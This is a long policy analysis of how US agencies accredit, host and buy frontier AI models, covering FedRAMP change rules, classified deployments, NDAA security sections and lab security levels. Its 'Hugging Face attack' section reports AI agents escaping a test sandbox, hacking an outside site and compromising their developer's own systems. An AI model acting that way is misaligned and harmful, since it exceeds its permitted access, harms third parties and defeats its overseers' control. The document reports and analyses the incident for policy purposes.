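The Defense Department's agreements of 1 May 2026 for levels 6 and 7 were with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the others, and its announcement (Oracle, 2026) has "lawful use" where the Department of War's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, has "lawful operational use". The department hasn't published the contracts, so it's unclear whether any of the other companies obtained exceptions like OpenAI's.

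Among the companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop leading models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds that can host other companies' models. NVIDIA makes the chips and publishes its own models, and Reflection is a young company that NVIDIA backs. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the department was already using tools from OpenAI and SpaceX for military scenarios, and that the new agreements extended their use to everyday operations.

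The department's announcement shows that it had reached agreements, but not that it had approved eight working systems. According to the release, the companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products, so that work was still to come. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI was now approved for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson told it that some companies were still finalising the details of their contracts. Amazon and Microsoft had level 6 clouds before May, so the uncertainty is mostly about which models were already authorized and about everything at level 7.

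The department also didn't give a date for the models' arrival or say what it would pay. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* reports that users would reach the new tools through GenAI.mil, and a department official told Federal News Network that the platform would expand to levels 6 and 7. ChatGPT Mil and Grok joined GenAI.mil in August with level 5 approval, so their arrival doesn't show whether the classified versions were ready.

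The agreements strengthen the department's bargaining position even if some of the systems came late. Michael said that relying on one partner had been irresponsible and that the department now had several suppliers, including "open source" ones. With more suppliers, the department can more easily replace a lab that refuses the any-lawful-use clause, so it can more easily insist on the clause.

### Does custody amount to control?

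By putting Claude Gov on a classified network, the lab has come close to handing that copy of the model to the state. The department and its partners hold the weights, and the department decides who uses the model and when to install a new one. Secrecy strengthens the department's position, because journalists and courts would struggle to learn about a breach that the lab can't see. The lab also loses the reports of failures and misuse that help it improve its commercial products.

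| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's February agreement | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the system | The department and its partners | A cloud host, with OpenAI running the safety software | The department, or any host it chooses |
| Can the developer see the prompts? | No | OpenAI doesn't say, though it says it can verify its limits | No |
| Can the developer block a use? | No | Yes, by OpenAI's account | No |
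| Limits on use | Two bans, in the contract | Lawful purposes, with exceptions for surveillance and weapons | Whatever the public licence says |
| Does the department need the developer for a new version? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it may only have to download it |

But the copy is static and falls behind the public version within months, while Hegseth wants military users to have the newest models. Only the lab can train a replacement, so the department has to go back to the lab, which can refuse. The copy also keeps the lab's training, so a military user who met refusals like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have to ask Anthropic for help. The department could perhaps retrain its copy if its contract allowed that and it had the skilled people, but it isn't publicly known whether either condition is met.

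The government's conduct in February suggests that having a copy of the model wasn't enough. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide its services without the two bans. Anthropic already couldn't see, change or switch off the copy he had. He may have wanted future models, or he may have thought the contract limits would bind his own officials. Either reason implies that Anthropic still had something he couldn't get from the copy.

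The government's custody of its copy also has little effect on the rest of the lab. Anthropic trained a special model for these customers, which took some of its researchers' time, but the deployment gave officials no say in its research, hiring or products for the public. Classified deployment is the shallowest form of influence on the scale set out at the start, even though the government has almost complete control over that one copy.

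### Where the state needs the lab least

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The department can copy it onto a secret network, adapt it to its own data and keep using it indefinitely. The developer doesn't need a clearance, because its staff never access the system. The developer can't impose a usage policy beyond its published licence or withdraw copies already downloaded. The department still needs an approved host, testing and an authorizing official's signature, since those requirements apply to the system regardless of the model.

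Michael described working with open-source suppliers as a new effort for the department, and the President's June memorandum directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers. Open weights suit officials who want to avoid further disputes with suppliers over missions. Open weights also make testing easier, because the department's own experts can examine them directly. However, nobody can yet determine a model's intentions from its weights, and the department would have to look for hidden faults without the developer's help.

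Using a published model also has disadvantages for the department. If the model is less capable than the best closed ones, the department gains control but gives up capability. And because the developer doesn't depend on the department's approval, officials have little influence over how it trains its next model, whom it hires or what it releases. The May agreements with NVIDIA and Reflection may provide engineers and support that a download doesn't, and officials would regain some influence if a developer came to rely on the payments.

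## Replacing an approved model with a newer version

Officials approve a system as it stands on the day they sign, but labs release new models every few months. A new model has different weights, but the lab can run it on the same servers, behind the same chat page and under the same administrators. Most of what an assessor found about the old system therefore still holds, but the evidence about the old model's answers doesn't apply to the new one.

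Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example tests its assistant on 1,000 questions from caseworkers. The old model answers 950 correctly and the new one 970. All 30 of the new model's mistakes could still be on questions the old one got right, and caseworkers who had learned which answers to double-check would then be checking the wrong ones. The agency can find this out only by running its questions on the new model. Whether it can do that before the switch depends on where the model runs.

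### Certified cloud services

NIST's definition left it unclear whether a new model is a significant change. FedRAMP has settled this for the services it certifies. A new model is normally a significant change, but the lab can make the change without asking for approval.

Under the older procedure, described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a lab needed permission to replace an approved model. It met with the agency's authorizing official and submitted an analysis of the security effects. An independent assessor wrote a test plan, and the lab could install the new model only after the official approved the plan. The assessor then tested the installed model, and the official could accept it or make the lab go back to the previous version. FedRAMP called the process a "devastating bottleneck".

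In February 2026 FedRAMP's board backed a new procedure for changes to certified services. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers would no longer have to ask the government's permission to improve their own service just because they had a government customer. The procedure was optional at first. It has applied to new 20x certifications since July, and from January 2027 it will also apply to existing 20x certifications and the older Rev5 certifications, with a grace period of some months.

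FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by how much they disturb the service. Routine changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice. Providers must notify their agency customers within 10 business days after finishing an "adaptive" change, and at least 30 business days before starting a "transformative" one. FedRAMP lists adding models to an approved AI service as adaptive, as long as the change doesn't expose federal data to new services. It lists a new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, for instance by training on it, as transformative. FedRAMP edited the rule in October without changing either example.

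The table applies the rule to a hypothetical lab that finishes adding a model on 1 March 2027 and plans to start work on a larger change on 3 May.

| | New model in the existing chat service | New feature that sends agency data to another company |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Adaptive | Transformative |
| First notice to agencies | By 15 March, two weeks after the switch | By 22 March, six weeks before work starts |
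| Final plans | Not required | By 19 April |
| Later notices | None | Within five business days of finishing, and again within five of completing the checks |
| Whose permission the lab needs | Nobody's | Nobody's |

FedRAMP can require advance approval for a new model version only under a corrective action plan or another agreement with the provider. Caseworkers could therefore use a new model for two weeks before their agency receives formal notice.

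The lab also chooses the category. FedRAMP describes adaptive changes as ones that introduce no significant new security risks. Switching to a model that can work alone for hours with access to an agency's files might not fit that description, but a lab in a hurry has a reason to call the change adaptive. The lab must keep a record of its reasoning for FedRAMP and include a security or business analysis in the notice, so an alert official could catch a bad decision, though only after the model is in use. None of the notice's ten required items specifically concerns the accuracy of the model's answers or which requests it refuses.

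An agency that dislikes the new model can stop using the service or rescind its own authorization. It may not be able to keep using the old model, since OpenAI gives government developers only its latest family of models. The White House budget office's April 2025 guidance on buying AI advises agencies to require notice in their contracts before a vendor adds new AI features or components to a system they already use, and a new model seems to count as a component. But an agency has to negotiate that term, and a small agency buying a standard product has little leverage.

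### Classified networks

On a classified network, the department controls the switch, and each new Claude model must first pass the tests described earlier.

This testing became an issue in the lawsuit. Emil Michael, the under secretary, had warned in a March 2026 memo that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. A deployed copy doesn't change, so new behaviour can come only with a new version, which the testers would examine first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government never explained in its record why those tests would miss drift or hidden biases.

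Michael's worry has some basis, because no test can cover everything a model might do, and a fault that appears only in rare conditions could go undetected through several rounds of testing. But that is equally true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

| | Certified cloud service | Claude on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
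| Who decides when to switch | The lab or its host | The department |
| Who must test the new model first | Nobody outside the provider | The cloud provider and the department |
| When the customer learns of the change | Up to 10 business days afterwards | Before it happens |
| Can the customer keep the old model? | Only while the provider offers it | Yes, until it installs a replacement |

Secrecy may help the department test new versions of Claude, because Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, so questions that testers put to one version should still be unfamiliar to the next. A model does misleadingly well on questions it has seen in training. For that reason, the department's manual on testing AI requires test data independent of the contractor's training data, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer.

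### How long agencies wait

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April 2026. When it announced its FedRAMP approval on 27 April, it said agencies could already use GPT-5.5 in its government environment, so they waited four days at most. An assessment takes much longer than that, so the evidence for the approval almost certainly came from a service running earlier models and had very little to do with GPT-5.5.

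GPT-5.6 took longer to reach agencies. OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July (The Next Web, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off*, 2026). On 4 August, Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) that agencies could use it through the same certified ChatGPT Enterprise service. The wait was at most 26 days, because the service may have launched some days before the report.

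FedRAMP's new procedure probably didn't cause that wait, since it would have let OpenAI add the models before sending the notice. OpenAI may have needed the time to set up three models at once. It may also have been cautious because one of them had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The court's account of Claude doesn't give installation dates for particular versions, except in one unusual case when the government got a model before the public. Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. By about the middle of the month, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports, although ordinary customers could not yet buy it. A government customer can therefore get a new version early when the lab wants its help or goodwill.

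Military users have waited longest, though for new products rather than new versions. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). In mid-June 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's launch was still weeks away, but both products arrived on 31 August.

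### The 30-day demand

The Defense Department's leaders want new models much faster than that. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The strategy also makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for models. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, treats the 30-day deadline as an express directive.

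Courtney points out that authorizations in the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out 77 days after GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 had gone through a 90-day authorization starting on the day of its release, it would have reached military users on 22 July, 13 days after GPT-5.6 came out.

This comparison probably overstates the problem. Courtney's figures are for authorizing software in general, and replacing a model inside an already approved system should take less time. But he also describes a lot of repeated work. One service's test authority doesn't have to accept, or even read, another's evidence about the same model. Army approval to use a model on an office network doesn't automatically extend to field equipment. Every new version could restart each of these reviews.

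The strategy addresses this with a monthly board that can waive requirements. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise, and proposes a standing certification route with tiers of assurance instead. Congress has also asked for more structure. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence policy act requires a team that assesses AI models and writes department-wide standards for performance, testing and security. Judging by Courtney's summary, the act sets no minimum time for testing, so a determined official could meet both the act's requirements and the 30-day target with fairly limited testing.

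Replacing a model quickly can be safer, because old models have faults too and a newer one may be more reliable or harder to trick. A six-month delay also leaves users with a tool that the lab may no longer be improving. But 30 days is a short time to find out whether a new model has got worse at an important task, such as summarising an intelligence report without dropping a caveat. Testers could automate their questions, as providers already do with security checks under 20x, and run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks, giving the new one low-risk work first. This takes more computing power, but it is a better compromise than either a six-month review or a waiver.

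The 30-day demand gives the department some influence over labs' engineering priorities, because a lab that prepares its government release alongside the commercial one will look better to buyers than a lab that starts afterwards. But the demand applies only to the government's copy and only pushes labs to work faster, so it gives officials no reason to hold back a public release.

### Who decides what a government version refuses

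Like Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government are government variants. ChatGPT Mil has chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the department plans to add features over time. Grok for Government has different reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" for common tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. The announcements don't specify whether either chatbot refuses different requests from its public version. OpenAI's head of government sales said only that the company pairs its tools with clear safeguards and human judgement.

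The lab still decides what a variant refuses, because it does the training. Officials can ask for changes, reject a version after testing it, or buy from a competitor. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had no variant when it ran into the refusals in 2025 described earlier, so it had to ask the lab to loosen limits meant for the public. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, which would have made the same problem less likely at other agencies.

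The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in their case against Anthropic. It is better evidence of the government's dependence on its suppliers than of Anthropic's hostility, because a health agency could lose days during an outbreak waiting for a supplier to adjust a model.

A lab can also change its customers' permissions without making a new model. In September 2026 OpenAI offered every verified government entity access to Daybreak Blue, its programme for cyber defenders, at half the commercial price. The agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October. OpenAI decides who counts as verified and what the programme allows, so the government gets wider access as a customer, on OpenAI's terms.

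Procurement rules give officials a more direct say in how models behave. An executive order of July 2025 directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and the budget office issued guidance in December. The order requires fairly little proof. Vendors can show they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The order also directs officials to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

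Hegseth's strategy goes further for the military. It bars models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objectively truthful answers, and it required the AI office to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" by 9 April 2026 and use them as another primary buying criterion. The strategy doesn't define objectivity. Factual accuracy is fairly easy to measure, but on a disputed political question the result would depend on who wrote the benchmark. These rules could affect a lab more than any security control, because training a separate model for each customer is expensive and the lab might prefer to change the model it sells to everyone. Most labs would probably first try adjusting only the government's system prompt, which costs almost nothing.

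### Delaying a public release

The clearest case of officials changing a release came in June 2026 and didn't involve accreditation. Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here* reports that OpenAI had spent a month showing GPT-5.6 to federal officials and expected at most a staggered launch. Officials instead asked it to limit the preview to about 20 companies, which the government approved one by one, as *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026) also reports. OpenAI complied, and the preview began on 26 June, but the company objected to the arrangement becoming standard practice.

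The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer questions, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. The department cleared the model, and OpenAI released it publicly 13 days after the preview began. Officials were acting under a June executive order that set up a supposedly voluntary review. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn public access to two of its models after a federal directive.

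There is no public case of accreditation having the same effect. The old FedRAMP procedure came closest, because a company that ran a single service would have had to hold back an improvement from all its customers while an agency considered it. Companies avoided this by building separate government editions, so the public still got new releases on time. A lab can now add a model and give notice afterwards, so it has even less reason to let a government customer affect its commercial schedule.

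There is no known case of accreditation making a lab keep selling an old model. The department can keep an old Claude on a classified network for as long as it likes, and that copy could outlast the commercial version by years. Anthropic would not have to keep offering the old model to anyone else, though its engineers might still need to know how it behaves if the department asked for help.

Officials have the most say over versions made specially for them. They can ask a lab for a model that refuses fewer requests, and if they don't like the result, they can decline to install it and wait for a better one. The lab can still refuse to make it. To influence the public version, officials need some other power, such as the review that delayed GPT-5.6. Commerce tested that model's behaviour, while FedRAMP had certified the service that later delivered it to agencies. FedRAMP could require a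 model to pass a Commerce test before it is added to a certified service. Its current rules don't require this, and adding the requirement would bring back the wait for permission that FedRAMP abolished in February.

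## Applying security rules to the lab's own systems

The authorization boundary normally excludes a lab's training clusters. It usually also excludes the research code, the master copy of the weights, and the test environments where staff try out a model before release. An agency can therefore have good evidence of how a lab protects the government's questions and answers, but hardly any of how it protects the model.

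A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. Suppose a lab keeps a model in five places: on a secret network, in Amazon's government region, in two commercial data centres and on a research cluster. Officials have examined only the first two. A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights will target whichever copy is easiest to reach, so the strict rules on the secret network protect the military's data without making the model much harder to steal.

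GSA's newest contract terms do not close this gap. Its clause on language models, in force since 19 October 2026, applies when the government buys a model and puts its own data through it. According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause covers notices of model changes and security incidents but excludes certain internal systems that the government neither receives nor accesses. A research cluster would normally fit that description. The exclusion makes sense because the clause is about government data, and the cluster holds none.

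### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

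One of the GPT-5.6 models also took part in the attack, and Kelley reported that agencies had access to that family by 4 August. OpenAI (2026) had disclosed the attack on 21 July but did not publish its technical report until 26 August, so agencies had the models for about three weeks before they could read a full account of what had gone wrong.

FedRAMP's rules gave it no reason to step in. OpenAI had earned its certificate in April with evidence about the government service, and none of the indicators covers whether a company can contain a model during a test. The behaviour behind the attack did not emerge until May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings. An assessor who examined the research environment in the spring might therefore have found nothing.

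There is no public report that the attack reached government data or the certified service. Agencies still have reason to care about the research systems, because their next model comes from there. FedRAMP's integrity checks can't rule out that someone altered the weights before release.

A wider boundary would probably have done more to help people notice the problem than to prevent it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. In a certified service, FedRAMP's reporting rules might have alerted somebody outside the company to such events. But OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models pursued aims their makers did not intend. FedRAMP assessors know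 how to check a list of accounts, but few would know how to judge whether a model's aims match what its makers intended.

OpenAI brought in outsiders, including the security company CrowdStrike and the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two research groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis is detailed, but those dates exclude most of the weeks of warning signs. An inspector with legal powers could have chosen which dates to examine.

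FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded to the attack by telling vendors that are slow to fix flaws to stay out of government, according to a July headline in Nextgov. Faster fixes would make certified services harder for such agents to break into, but they would not improve security at the laboratory the agents came from.

### The defence act's security framework

Congress's biggest step towards closing the gap is section 1513 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which orders the defence secretary to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI the department buys, and then to make contractors follow it.

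The definitions in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) extend the framework to any AI system the department acquires and everything involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, weights, methods, training data and the software for testing whether the model is trustworthy. Security has to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The strictest tier must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which include classified networks.

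Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented lab with the Gulf shareholder, sells the Defense Department a variant of its public chatbot. Officials could reasonably treat the public model's weights as part of the variant's development, because the variant began as a copy of them. Larkfield would then have to protect its main commercial product to a military standard. The requirement would in effect cover the whole company, which is further than most accreditation rules reach.

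Larkfield might avoid it by selling through a partner. The section applies to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the department, so a lab that only supplies a model to Palantir may not be covered unless the department requires its contractors to impose the same duty on their suppliers. The section also tells the department to tailor its rules narrowly, where practicable, and to weigh their benefits against the downside of slowing AI development. An official who thought the burden too heavy could cite both instructions to argue for reducing it.

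The framework must build on existing programmes as far as feasible, and the text names the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect certain government information on their own networks. For controlled unclassified information, the usual standard is a NIST list of 110 requirements. CMMC is a better starting point than FedRAMP because it already applies to a company's own networks, but it protects only government information. Section 1513 would extend it to the contractor's own assets.

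Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. There is no public sign that the department has finished the framework, and it is unclear whether it sent the update. In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) predicted in *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on the act, that the department would put speed first, given Hegseth's January strategy. They urged Congress to check that the department takes risks such as tampering seriously when it weighs costs and benefits.

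The department then suspended CMMC's second phase, due on 10 November, while a task force reviews the programme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). The first phase, in which contractors assess themselves, continues. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the suspension was partly due to companies' difficulty in meeting the existing standards.

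CMMC began in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and the department finalized it in autumn 2025, nearly six years later. At that pace, the AI framework would bind contractors around the end of 2031. The department could move faster by reusing CMMC's assessors and contract clauses, if those survive the review.

The neighbouring section 1512 has firmer dates but concerns the AI that the department itself uses. It called for a security policy within 180 days and a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The Washington Examiner commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* argued that the report could matter far beyond the Pentagon, since Congress asked the department to recommend any further powers it needs. It is unclear whether the department met either date.

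Lawmakers are also considering duties to report incidents. The House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in its draft act for fiscal 2027, along with a framework for deploying models more quickly. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Reporting seems the right tool for a case like the July attack, but the Senate bill targets commercial models already in use, and the OpenAI model mainly responsible for that attack was not available to any customer.

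### Federal land in return for lab security

On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden issued *Executive Order 14141* (White House, 2025). It offered companies leases on federal land for data centres capable of training frontier models, with security conditions attached. The companies would own the data centres and pay their costs, including a market price for the land.

| Subject | What the company would have had to do |
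|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for protecting everything at the site, including model weights |
| Staff | Propose rules on who could enter and what they could handle |
| Testing | Sign an agreement with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models for national security risks |
| Investors | Report its funding, and limit the role of anyone the defence or energy secretary objected to on national security grounds |
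| Government use | Commit, as appropriate, to offering models for national security work at no worse than market rates |

These conditions covered nearly everything that accreditation leaves out. The investor condition was broader than the foreign-ownership test because it let a secretary object to any person, American or foreign. The order also tied accreditation directly to training. It required the defence secretary to issue rules within a year to protect computing hardware at the department's sites. The rules were to include FedRAMP's high-impact standards and penalties for violations.

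President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, almost six months before those rules were due (Federal Register, 2025). The White House objected to the order's "DEI and climate requirements" in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order would have required companies to supply their sites with new clean power. The revocation therefore ended the security conditions along with provisions that the new administration disliked for other reasons, and nobody found out whether labs would have accepted the conditions. A lab could have avoided them by building on private land, so the offer was worth most to a company short of sites or electricity.

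### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator would assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors would oversee everything.

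The accord applies to the lab's own work from training onwards, where FedRAMP has no role. Its commitment that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" reads like a direct response to the summer's incidents. But the accord's wording, as reported in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is about how models behave and includes no specific commitment to prevent theft of the weights. Section 1513 mainly addresses theft and tampering, so the two would complement each other if both had force.

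The accord has no legal force; Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire an auditor it likes, and the findings go to its own board. This resembles the arrangement that allowed Microsoft's digital escorts, except that no government official reads the findings.

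The leaders of Microsoft and Palantir and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Their companies host or deliver many of the models that the government uses. The signatories did accept that lawmakers might one day turn the commitments into law, and Congress could copy the plan for regular meetings on standards.

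### RAND's five security levels

All of these efforts need a way to rate a lab's security. The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The scale grades a lab by the kind of attacker its defences could probably stop from stealing the weights.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | RAND's rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
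| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's intelligence service on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND thought level 5 would take at least five years to reach and would need help from the government's security agencies. No lab is publicly known to have reached it. Labs have adopted the scale anyway. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, for example, recommends protection in line with particular RAND levels as the company's models become more dangerous. The SL5 Task Force began work in 2025 on what a level-5 lab would need, reasoning that companies must choose buildings and hardware years before they use them.

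RAND's scale does not translate neatly into the government's, because FedRAMP and the Defense Department grade a system by the harm a leak of its data would cause, while RAND grades it by the strength of the attackers it can resist. A Class D service could probably resist the criminals in RAND's level 3, but this is a guess, since no assessor tests it against RAND's categories. FedRAMP does not require a provider to show that it could hold off a state that made the theft a national priority.

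Impact level 6 comes closer, because its separate machines, isolated network and staff of cleared citizens are the sort of protection that RAND's top levels call for. But level 6 is designed to guard a finished model and the secrets that users type into it. Training is much harder to isolate, because hundreds of researchers may run experiments every day and want to look at the results. Under RAND's scale, a lab can limit insiders without relying on citizenship, for example by using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs, so that even administrators can't copy them.

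A level-5 lab could still have an accident like OpenAI's, because RAND designed the scale for thieves trying to get in. Strict isolation would make it harder for an agent to get out without making it less inclined to try.

### Soft nationalization

Some writers want or expect the government to use purchases, land and security help to gain influence over labs. This is called soft nationalization, because officials would gain some of an owner's powers without buying shares. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke popularised the phrase in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), which forecast that the US would gradually increase its control over labs and would probably not take them over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that labs could not resist Chinese espionage alone and would end up working with the government much as large defence contractors do.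 The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed, more modestly, that the government help companies get power and permits for data centres if they accept strict security.

The case for putting security conditions on sales to the government is that a lab bears only part of the harm when its weights are stolen. The lab loses some business, but the country could face a rival's military using the same model, and the lab has no commercial reason to spend enough to prevent that. Conditions on sales also need less new law than a licensing system. The President's June 2026 order on frontier models strengthens the case for them because it forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products, according to Defense One (2026). A condition that binds only companies that choose to sell to the government probably doesn't count as a licence.

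The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports such conditions and lists section 1513 in its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Crowell & Moring expects the section to influence security standards in the wider market because the department buys so much.

Critics doubt that the government buys enough AI for that to work. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year, including $200 million from the Defense Department, and that guarding every copy of its weights to the department's standard costs $500 million. The lab would be $300 million better off without the department, even before counting the cost of serving it. Actual bargaining has also been about other things, such as price. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, GSA and OpenAI announced a deal that waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access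 and cyber defense*). There is no public sign that GSA asked for anything about OpenAI's research systems in return.

The reply is that labs also want to prevent theft. If the lab in the example would have spent $400 million on security anyway, the department's standard costs it only another $100 million, and the contract is worth keeping. The government can also offer land, electricity and warnings from its intelligence agencies. This argument seems right for moderate conditions but is less convincing for level 5, where the extra cost could be many times the value of the contract and the rules would slow research.

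Another objection is that heavy conditions favour the largest companies. Experience with CMMC gives this some support, since ordinary contractors have struggled with requirements far lighter than those RAND proposes for its top levels. A small lab might have to give up military work or depend on a cloud host, which would strengthen Amazon and Microsoft. The conditions would also make little sense for a developer that publishes its weights, because anyone can already download them.

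Supporters can answer that the rules need not apply to everyone. Section 1513 gives priority to the most capable systems and calls for requirements that fit each company's task. The 2025 order required the government to pick at least one proposal from a group of small or medium-sized companies, if a qualified group applied, and required plans to offer spare computing power to start-ups. Those provisions would have helped small firms get computing power, but they would not have made a secure laboratory cheaper to run.

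The objection that officials would misuse the power politically is harder to answer. The Defense Department has already turned the administration's rules on "ideological neutrality" into contract terms. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that contractors must respond within 15 business days to a written notice about a model's answers, and that the department can treat a failure to correct them as a breach of a material term. The Biden order combined security with clean energy and labour standards, which its opponents also saw as political. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that when officials limited the first customers for GPT-5.6, Sam Altman accepted the safety testing but objected to "the idea of the government picking the customers".

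Officials can put pressure on a lab without accreditation. The June directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was an export-control order, unrelated to any government purchase. Published security standards might even restrain officials, because a lab could cite them when asked to do more than they require. Section 1513 offers some of this protection because it ties its requirements to theft and tampering, which would make it hard to justify a rule about a model's political opinions. But the section gives labs no way to appeal, so a company that thought a demand had little to do with security would depend on whatever procedure the department chose to write.

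## Losing approval and being excluded

A lab that loses an approval can usually find out why and fix the problem. Suppose FedRAMP finds that Larkfield AI, the invented lab, has stopped patching its government chatbot on time. Larkfield would probably get a corrective action plan first, and could lose its certificate if it ignored the plan. It could then fix the service and apply again, and its public chatbot would keep running throughout.

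A facility clearance can end in much the same way. If a security review turns up serious weaknesses, DCSA can invalidate the clearance until the company corrects them, and revoke it if the company never does. A clearance can also end because a company has finished its last classified contract and no longer needs access.

Contracts end more easily than approvals. A contract expires, and the government can usually terminate it early for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. An agency that prefers another chatbot doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the old one.

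If officials think a company is dishonest or incompetent, they can debar it from new federal contracts, normally for up to three years. They must first give the company their reasons and let it respond. Other contractors generally can't give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial products.

Anthropic is the only frontier lab known to have been excluded while it held a clearance and security approvals. Officials used none of these procedures to exclude it.

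### From the ultimatum to the exclusion

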